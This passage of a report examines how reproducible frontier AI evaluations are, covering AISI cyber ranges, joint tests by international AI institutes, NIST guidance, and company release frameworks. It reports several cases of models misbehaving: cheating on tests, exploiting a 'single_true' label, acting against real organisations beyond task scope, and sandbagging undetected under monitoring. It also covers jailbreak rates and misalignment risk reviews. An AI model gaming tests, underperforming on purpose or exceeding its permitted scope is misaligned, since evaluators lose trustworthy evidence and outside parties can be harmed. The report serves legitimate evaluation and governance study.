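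The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). If all 67 attempts had worked and AISI had counted them as successes, GPT-5.4's success rate would have been about 14 percentage points too high. Evaluators can remove such runs, but to find them they have to search the record of what the model did.

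Zero Energy makes this harder to judge because AISI planted no route, so it had no intended solution to compare with a run. A model that exploited the router error was doing what AISI had asked, even though AISI had not intended the error.

Faulty tests can also make scores too low. CyberScoop reports that AISI once gave a model a misconfigured task that was impossible to solve. Failing such a task is not evidence of what the model can do. A test administrator can see a plank blocking a robot's lane, but a broken network may look just like a difficult one. Until a model solved Zero Energy, a failed run could have meant that the network was impossible to break into. The Astra models' successes showed that it could be solved, which made GPT-5.6 Sol's failures stronger evidence about its abilities.

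Some of these problems occurred together in July 2026, when AISI made 122 runs with seven models to compare an existing range with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten runs, models used their internet access to act against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions. In some runs, misconfigured instructions had led the model to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the task. One model also left material online that models in later runs found and used, so those runs were not independent.

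AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It has also promised to check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. These changes make the tests safer but may also affect scores. A model that could freely download tools in June may do worse under the new controls, so evaluators should not treat its old and new results as directly comparable.

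### When the hardest test is too easy

The Last Ones has 32 steps, so AISI could compare models that could not yet finish it by how many steps they completed. This gave the test some of the range of difficulty that NIST builds into its apparatuses. But the step count could not distinguish between models that completed the whole attack. In April, AISI warned that simulated networks without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models.

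AISI's shorter tests had a similar problem. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had solved the six longest tasks in these tests, which take experts at least eight hours each, in every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not estimate how long a task the best models could complete. The limit keeps the tests useful for comparing models over time by restricting what they can do, so a low score under it would be poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

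Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Each of the three models tested on Zero Energy either failed every time or succeeded every time, so their success rates cannot show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed only about a third of the time and two-fifths of the money. NIST also records both speed and completeness. However, a faster server would shorten a run and a price cut would make it cheaper without any change in the model's ability.

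A test with several levels of difficulty stays useful for longer as models improve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, another evaluator, reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The model solved none in the "Elite" category, so the test can still measure improvement. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose slightly from easy to hard. Raising a robot's hurdle never makes it easier, but evaluators cannot assume that challenges which look harder to people will also be harder for a model.

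AISI said in May that it was developing new ranges, improving its existing ones and adding active defences. In December, it said it expected to test other companies' leading models. AISI could use defences to give Zero Energy several settings. It could correct the router, turn the missing Windows protection back on and then add a security team, making one change at a time, as NIST does with lighting and wetness. Companies would also learn from the results which defence stopped the model.

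### Can anyone else run the tests?

Outsiders can use much of AISI's software, including Inspect, its program for running evaluations, and its tools for isolating models and reading the records of their runs. AISI has not announced a public release of the ranges themselves. An evaluator could buy a similar network from SpecterOps, whose *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones. But a score from a similar network would not show whether AISI's result was reproducible, especially since one wrong router setting can change where the attack begins.

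AISI has good reason to be careful about publishing a range, since a developer could train a model on that exact network. A later success might show only that the model remembered the route. AISI could reduce this risk by waiting to publish a range until it no longer uses that range to judge new models. The Last Ones would be a good candidate, because the best models can already complete it.

An outside laboratory could not repeat the November test without OpenAI's help, even with an exact copy of Zero Energy, because AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI does not offer that version to the public.

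## When several evaluators test the same AI model

Outsiders cannot repeat AISI's Zero Energy test, so most of the evidence on whether AI evaluations reproduce comes from easier tests of models that anyone can download. Much of it comes from the international network of government AI institutes, whose members completed three joint testing exercises as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

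### One maths test, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, all three asked the model to reason step by step and put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same ones. Yet Singapore recorded 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

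The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on how much the model could write and the program that extracted the final answer from its text. A tight limit can cut a model off before it gives its answer, and a faulty program can fail to extract a correct answer. After the teams aligned their settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

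The share of answers that Singapore counted as wrong fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about three-fifths of Llama's apparent mistakes came from the test. The original score looked plausible, and the teams investigated it only because they had two others to compare it with. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a similar error could lead a lone evaluator to conclude that a model lacks an ability it has.

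A gap of 1.6 percentage points remained between the British and American scores. If the margins the two institutes reported (0.6 and 0.5 points) are standard errors, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. The British team used different worked examples, which may explain some of the gap.

On a second test, SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The model had to answer questions about a text and recognise when the text did not contain the answer. It scored 73.3 out of 100 with Britain's basic instructions and 77.5 with Singapore's, which added four examples. The American team let the model reason first and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The gap is weak evidence about reproducibility, because the teams did not run the same test, but it shows how much elicitation can raise a score. If the capability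 threshold had been 80, only the American institute would have reported that the model had crossed it.

### Translations and graders

The second exercise, which ran until February 2025, tested safeguards instead of abilities. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral Large and Gemma 2 responded to harmful or manipulative prompts in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Comparing their results with Singapore's could have shown directly how reproducible the test was, but the report does not appear to do this.

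The exercise did show how translation can change a task. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy". In another, the translator changed the English word "Hello" to the Malay "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because it was not an English word. Even a faithfully translated prompt can have a different right answer in another country. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violations when the Canadian team graded it, because the copyright had expired in Canada.

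An AI model graded every response, and people then checked its work. They disagreed about 18.9% of the Japanese responses, and about more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The Japanese team published detailed counts for 400 prompts:

| | Unacceptable responses, according to people | Unacceptable responses, according to the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 |

The AI grader raised no false alarms but missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable responses and almost two-thirds of Model 2's. A site that relied on it would report that 90% of Model 1's responses were acceptable, while a site that used people would report 80%. Across the languages, the most common reason for disagreement was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, because the AI grader often gave credit for the warning.

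Human graders also vary in their judgments. A French and an English grader reached different verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw a response again. The graders could also see the AI's verdict, which may have influenced theirs. The Japanese team recommends hiding it in future.

### Two accounts of one experiment

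The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that plan and use tools to complete a task. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Besides translating each task, the teams had to decide how much of each tool's code to translate. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI graders disagreed with people on an average of 23% and 28% of the agents' runs. A grader of agents can miss more because it has to judge every action as well as the final answer.

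In the other part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on hacking challenges. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls them Model E and Model F. The institutes started from a common set-up, with ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens, then each changed different settings. The exercise was therefore better suited to finding causes of disagreement than to measuring how closely the institutes agreed.

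Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect on the success rate. Temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, affected only one of the two models. Seah and colleagues report that Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F hardly changed, but UK AISI's summary of the same exercise gives the opposite result. Seah and colleagues are probably right, since two of the analyses in their full report agree and they offer an explanation: Model F's other settings already prevented it from choosing very unlikely words. A team that copied only the temperature could therefore still get different results.

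Model E used up its token budget in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder challenges, compared with 19% for Model F, which tended to give up early. Doubling Model E's budget to 5 million tokens barely improved its results. But a more capable model may make good use of a much larger budget, as Mythos Preview did on AISI's simulated network.

When a model attempts a task several times, two teams can report different results from identical records. Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier challenges in some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same with 39. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, an evaluator who averages ten attempts will report about 20% success, while one who counts the task as solved if any of the ten succeeds will count it as solved 89% of the time.

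The models also encountered faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI says the tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

### What another team has to copy

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's July meeting in Seoul, where the members discussed written guidance and open questions. It does not mention a fourth joint exercise. The guidance, published that month by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers many of the settings that had caused trouble. Another team would need at least these details to repeat a test:

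| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and the company running it, since some providers serve a compressed copy or one that can read less text at a time |
| Prompts | The full wording, including worked examples and the form of the answer |
| Tools | The scaffold, the software available to the model and whether it can use the internet |
| Token budget | The limit for each attempt and how much reasoning the model may do |
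| Attempts | The number per task and how they combine into a score |
| Grader | The scoring rules, or the grading model and its instructions, with a check against human graders |
| Refusals | Which safeguards were active and how refusals count |

How an evaluator counts refusals can change a score considerably. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 20, its success rate is 60% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. Neither figure shows whether the model could have done the tasks it refused.

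Copying every setting does not guarantee identical answers. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely next word, but its answers can vary because of how the provider batches requests. A second team should therefore run several trials and compare the spread of scores as well as the average.

Evaluators can also fit their prompts too closely to the test questions. If they try 50 prompts and report the score of the best one, that prompt may have happened to suit those questions. The network recommends using separate questions for improving the prompts and for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to improve the prompts and the rest for the final score. Another team that repeats the test with new questions is then less likely to get a lower score.

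*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 study inspired by the GSM8K discrepancy, shows how much the answer format can affect a model's score. Five models answered the same questions about social bias, first as multiple choice and then as open questions. The share of safe answers rose from 83% to 99.2%. On a general-knowledge test, the same change lowered the average score from 85.4% to 76.2%, so the open format was not easier in general.

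The study also raises doubts about Norton and Flynn's advice for robots, which is to test a familiar system alongside the new one and report which does better. On a test of whether models resist telling users what they want to hear, a scaffold that split up each task cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. A site testing without the scaffold would have found a gap of 38 points between the models, and a site using it would have found a gap of about 2. The study is one researcher's work, and Opus, one of the models tested, helped build the testing software. None of the tests measured a dangerous capability, so the size of the effect on tests that do is unknown.

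The network's guidance covers only tests with automatic grading and leaves most problems specific to agents to other documents. It also excludes studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Evaluators use both agent tests and these studies to judge dangerous capabilities, so some of the most consequential results still lack common rules from the network.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets out what a company should tell readers about how it tested its model. McCaslin and colleagues developed it after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It has six groups of requirements:

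- **Threat:** what danger the test relates to, which results would change the conclusion, and an example question
- **Test and grading:** the number and type of questions, the origin of the scoring criteria, and how well graders agree
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods used to draw out its abilities
- **Performance:** typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions
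- **Baseline:** how people performed on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have disproved it, and any notable disagreement about it

The last group also covers how long staff had to interpret the results before the model's release. A company that finished testing the night before launch would have little time to investigate a surprising score.

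Some details could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues let a company leave these out of the public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The reader then has to trust that body, but no longer relies on the company alone.

Published reports are often inadequate, according to McCaslin and colleagues. Some give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which can make it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Others report that a model beat the average human without explaining who the humans were. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a published test of laboratory procedures but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The score therefore should not be compared with results from the original version.

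These are examples rather than a survey, and the graded report McCaslin and colleagues use as an illustration is not real. AI developers averaged 40 points out of 100 for openness about their models in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index covers much more than dangerous-capability evaluations, so it cannot show how many reports would meet STREAM.

A report could meet every STREAM requirement and still describe a poor test, because the standard covers only the reporting. Some readers may also be unable to repeat a well-reported test because it depends on a private model, scaffold or set of questions.

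### A proposal for safety claims at NeurIPS

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, enforce such disclosure. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, but a company may say that experts found no dangerous biological capability but publish neither the procedure nor the threshold. NeurIPS has not adopted the proposal.

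The rule would cover papers that use their results to argue that an advanced model is safe enough, adequately protected or below a danger threshold. The authors would list each such claim, its limits and the evidence needed to check it. They would then place it in one of three tiers:

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds little risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for rerunning the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
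| Controlled | Publication is risky but confidential review is possible | Private access for a review panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | Strong conclusions with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public explanation of the restriction | Background only, and no claim that a model is below a threshold or safe to release |

The restricted tier is the strictest part of the proposal. A company could keep a dangerous test entirely secret, but could not then use the result in a NeurIPS paper as proof that its model was safe. Reviewers would check the choice of tier, because authors might otherwise exaggerate the danger of publishing to avoid scrutiny.

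The controlled tier gives weaker assurance than the word "reproducibility" suggests. A panel can find mistakes by reading the prompts and scoring rules, but it must rerun the test to learn whether the score reproduces. The proposal draws on the computing society ACM's badge system, which separates material that reviewers have inspected from results that someone has validated. NeurIPS could require the same distinction within the controlled tier.

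A conference also has limited power over companies, which usually announce dangerous-capability results in their own model reports. Companies could leave these claims out of a paper or never submit one. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that company reports cite NeurIPS research, and that other major conferences adopted the earlier NeurIPS reproducibility checklist. The new rule might spread in the same way, but completing that checklist did not involve revealing evidence about companies' most sensitive tests.

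### NIST's guidance on AI tests

NIST's main guidance on the subject, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. NIST released the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The network's July guidance still links to that draft, and no later version has turned up. The draft has three parts: choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents, a property that a single average score can hide.

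A companion document on statistics from February 2026, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on a wider population of similar questions, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and always gets the same 50 right. If we treat the 1,000 answers as independent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. But the model has faced only 100 different questions, so the standard error for its generalized accuracy is 5 points. Reducing that error would require more questions rather than more attempts at the same ones.

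NIST recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. RoboArena's ranking formula has the same shape, with a rival robot policy in place of the question. NIST tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It can also show how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions. However, it cannot correct a grader that marks right answers wrong.

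Under both the AI guidance and NIST's robot standards, testers should define what they are measuring, record the exact system and settings, and report more than a single success. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a pass mark. But a robot standard also fixes the apparatus, whereas AI 800-2 explains how to choose and run a benchmark without prescribing one. Two laboratories could therefore follow it carefully and still produce scores that aren't comparable.

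In August 2026, NIST asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes a framework called TEVV-Athlon, in which an organisation puts an AI system through a set of events that suits its own purpose. A robot buyer similarly chooses 20 or 30 tests to represent a mission, but picks them from a shared list of standard methods, so another buyer can reuse the result of any one test. Organisations that design their own AI events will be able to reuse each other's results only if they agree to run some of the events in exactly the same way.

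## From scores to release decisions at AI companies

A bomb squad sets a minimum score for robots that it will have to use, whereas an AI company sets the threshold for a model that it wants to sell. The company also runs most of the tests itself and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. NIST's guidance on AI tests sets no passing scores, so the companies have written their own rules and published them as safety frameworks.

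### Three company frameworks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, compared 12 of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all 12 companies explain how they will update their frameworks, but only eight describe conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

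- It can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them, at all levels of severity and without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on regular risk reports, some of which go to outside reviewers. It also separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

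Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. Early-warning tests are part of a wider assessment, which ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, an internal body must then approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before a broad release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest edition, welcomes its new "tracked" levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

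| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Example of a threshold | The model can attack many hardened systems without human help. | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. | The model gives enough help with major cyberattacks to add harm on a severe scale. |
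| Evidence | Benchmarks, expert-led tests and outside testers | Test results, plus evidence about safeguards and the model's behaviour | Early-warning tests, then a wider risk assessment |
| Is a passing score fixed in advance? | Provisional scores in biology, but none published for Critical cyber ability | No single score | No single score |
| Who decides? | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders, with comments from outside reviewers on some reports | An internal governance body |
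| What follows? | Safeguards before release, and during development at Critical | A published risk report that argues how large the remaining risk is | A safety case that the internal body must approve |

### Provisional scores in biology

OpenAI comes closest to fixed scores in its biology tests. It uses four to judge whether a model is High, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Each has an "indicative threshold" based on how human experts performed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

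| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the four tests on its raw scores, and three if refusals count as successes. OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a refusal can hide an ability, and it treated Astra as High as a precaution. It gives no rule for how many tests a model must pass. It also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated or nearly so, and may retire them.

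For the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, OpenAI used three new tests and one existing test. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. OpenAI says thresholds for the new tests are difficult to set and that its figures are preliminary, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

A company that replaces its tests just as a stronger model arrives could be avoiding a bad result. OpenAI made this easy to check by reporting results on the two retired tests one last time. Astra scored 0% on one, where the old threshold was 30%, and 11% on the other, where it was 90%, so the change did not affect the rating.

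The 0% is odd, though, because picking at random would score about 20%. The task was to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and exactly one always did. The score therefore probably reflects how the model approached the task, for example by choosing too many candidates or none, and is poor evidence of what it knows. OpenAI retired the test for a different reason. Some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the software that included "single_true".

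### The evidence for "Critical"

OpenAI published no thresholds for its cyber tests, so Astra's rating depended on how OpenAI's experts weighed the results. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI doubted this result because Astra might have seen the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown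 flaws.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack real, hardened software, and supervised it without offering ideas. It broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

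In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems or a complete new attack on hardened targets. The expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical partly because it could not independently carry out complete attacks on hardened targets, and the same might be true of Astra, based on Irregular's evidence. The rating therefore appears to rest heavily on OpenAI's own two tests. OpenAI could have kept Astra at High by reading "many" more strictly.

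I think OpenAI was right to choose the higher rating, because a few weeks of testing cannot cover every attack a model might be able to carry out. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy network also supports that choice.

### What OpenAI did about release

The rating changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra but did not prevent its release. In August, OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It encrypted the model's files, restricted access to them and monitored the model whenever it used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that these measures delayed parts of the release.

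An earlier, longer pause came after AI agents running one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

OpenAI then released a version of Astra with safeguards to the public and limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. When OpenAI asked Astra to write a demonstration attack for a known type of flaw, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of the tasks and the version for approved defenders completed 92%.

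The release also depended on a judgment that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. In OpenAI's tests of prompts designed to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten such prompts would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model. Separate software also screens requests and answers, and OpenAI can ban accounts, so the real chance of success should be lower. But OpenAI has not published a figure for how low that chance must be.

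GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement, the first model at that level that the company had released outside its own walls. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed each rating from "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see which results counted, but only after the decision.

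By contrast, OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for security work, to selected customers, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Cyber had the same rating as the model that was released broadly.

Outside testing changed GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received access on 26 October. An early variant, tested with OpenAI's separate screening software turned off, rarely refused requests to help evade the checks DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release, which would have left little time to fix another problem.

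### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers its models as of 15 July. It considers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from such models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

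No test score could settle such a question, so Anthropic has to argue from several kinds of evidence: what its models can do, how they behave in tests, and whether its monitoring would catch them if they misbehaved. The report also discloses lapses, some of which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They include training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and giving unmonitored agents access to sensitive resources.

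METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's reports in 2026. For a March review, Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then sent a revised version during the review. METR expected Anthropic to make the same changes to the public version. Outside reviewers can therefore influence what a company claims.

In October 2026, METR published its review of the misalignment section of the August report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to believe that the company's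 monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR argues that the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Each more capable model therefore weakens the argument, even if it behaves no worse. Anthropic would then need either better evidence of alignment or much stronger monitoring to keep the same rating.

Low capability is also hard to establish if a model can hide what it can do. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on a test without its monitors detecting it. This does not show that Astra does so unprompted or that Anthropic's models did so, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of low capability than it was for earlier models.

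METR cannot block a release, and no published account shows that its October review changed one. The review's main effect was to inform the public which part of Anthropic's argument the conclusion depended on.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires a company to explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company normally does this by defining measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

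The code also requires evaluators to try to draw out as much ability as a realistic attacker could, and to guard against models that underperform on purpose. Companies must bring in independent evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone qualified.

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and describe how they set and assess capability thresholds. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They have 30 days to publish and justify any material change to the framework. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar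 approach.

None of these rules sets a passing score. Under California's law, a company could be fined for ignoring its own strict threshold but could comply by following a lenient one. This may discourage companies from making ambitious promises. OpenAI already keeps a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and notes that its internal practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. Some of its commitments in the *Preparedness Framework* may therefore be voluntary.

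### Fixed scores or judgment?

Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, which is a good reason not to tie a release to one score. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models' scores on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76% in three months. By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using its internal hacking exercises because they were saturated.

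The evidence on Astra shows how a fixed rule could also give the wrong answer. If OpenAI had defined Critical as 90% on ExploitBench, Astra would have qualified, though perhaps partly because it remembered old flaws. If OpenAI had instead required solving one of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, Astra would have stayed at High, because it solved none of them. OpenAI's experts could consider both results and give more weight to the attacks on real software.

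But relying on judgment lets a developer change the threshold after seeing the result. OpenAI did not announce beforehand what result would keep Astra below Critical, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have applied the same standard if the rating had been more burdensome. Anthropic's pause promise shows that a company can drop even a written commitment before having to keep it. A company might have good reasons for such a change, for example if rivals would continue while it paused, but it will find those reasons more persuasive the more it stands to lose by pausing.

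In both 2026 decisions, the companies chose the more cautious label. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on mixed evidence, and Anthropic raised its risk estimate when it could have defended the lower one. But neither label required the company to give up a product, so the two cases are weak evidence of what a company would do if its own judgment meant abandoning a profitable release.

A fixed score would be most useful as an alarm. The company would publish it before testing. A model that reached it would get the stronger safeguards unless the company publicly explained why the score was misleading, and a model that stayed below it would still need an expert assessment. OpenAI's indicative thresholds in biology already work roughly like this, and OpenAI could set similar ones for cybersecurity. It would have to replace them often, but each new threshold would be on record before the next model was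 tested.

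## Which robot-testing practices carry over to AI

The table compares the cases by whether the test gives the same result when repeated, what happens when developers prepare for it, and what decision follows from the score.

| Case | Same result twice? | Preparation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's response-robot tests | Any site can copy the terrain, but no published comparison of scores between sites has turned up. | NIST encourages practice, which mostly improved the robots. | Buyers choose which robots to consider. |
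| RoboCup Rescue | Teams use standard lanes, but settings and rivals change each year. | Teams rehearse every lane except the maze. | Judges give awards, and organisers revise the tests. |
| DARPA's challenges | Teams had one or two scored runs in the finals. | A surprise task and unseen courses limited rehearsal. | DARPA awarded prizes. |
| NIST's drone lanes | A second examiner can rescore the photos. | Pilots practise, and could memorise the eye test. | A department may ground or retrain a pilot. |
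| Mcity's driving tests | The fixed test repeats each case three times. The random test gives an estimate with some error. | Traffic changes on every lap, but the simulator is public. | Nobody has to act on the result. |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Outsiders cannot repeat the hardest test. | AISI has not published the ranges. | Companies can use the result to support a risk rating. |
| Joint tests by AI institutes | Three sites got scores up to 6.5 points apart before they aligned their settings. | Some questions were public, so models may have seen them. | The institutes improve their methods. |
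| AI companies' evaluations | Many reports omit details that another team would need. | A developer may gain from a low score. | The company adds safeguards, delays the release or goes ahead. |

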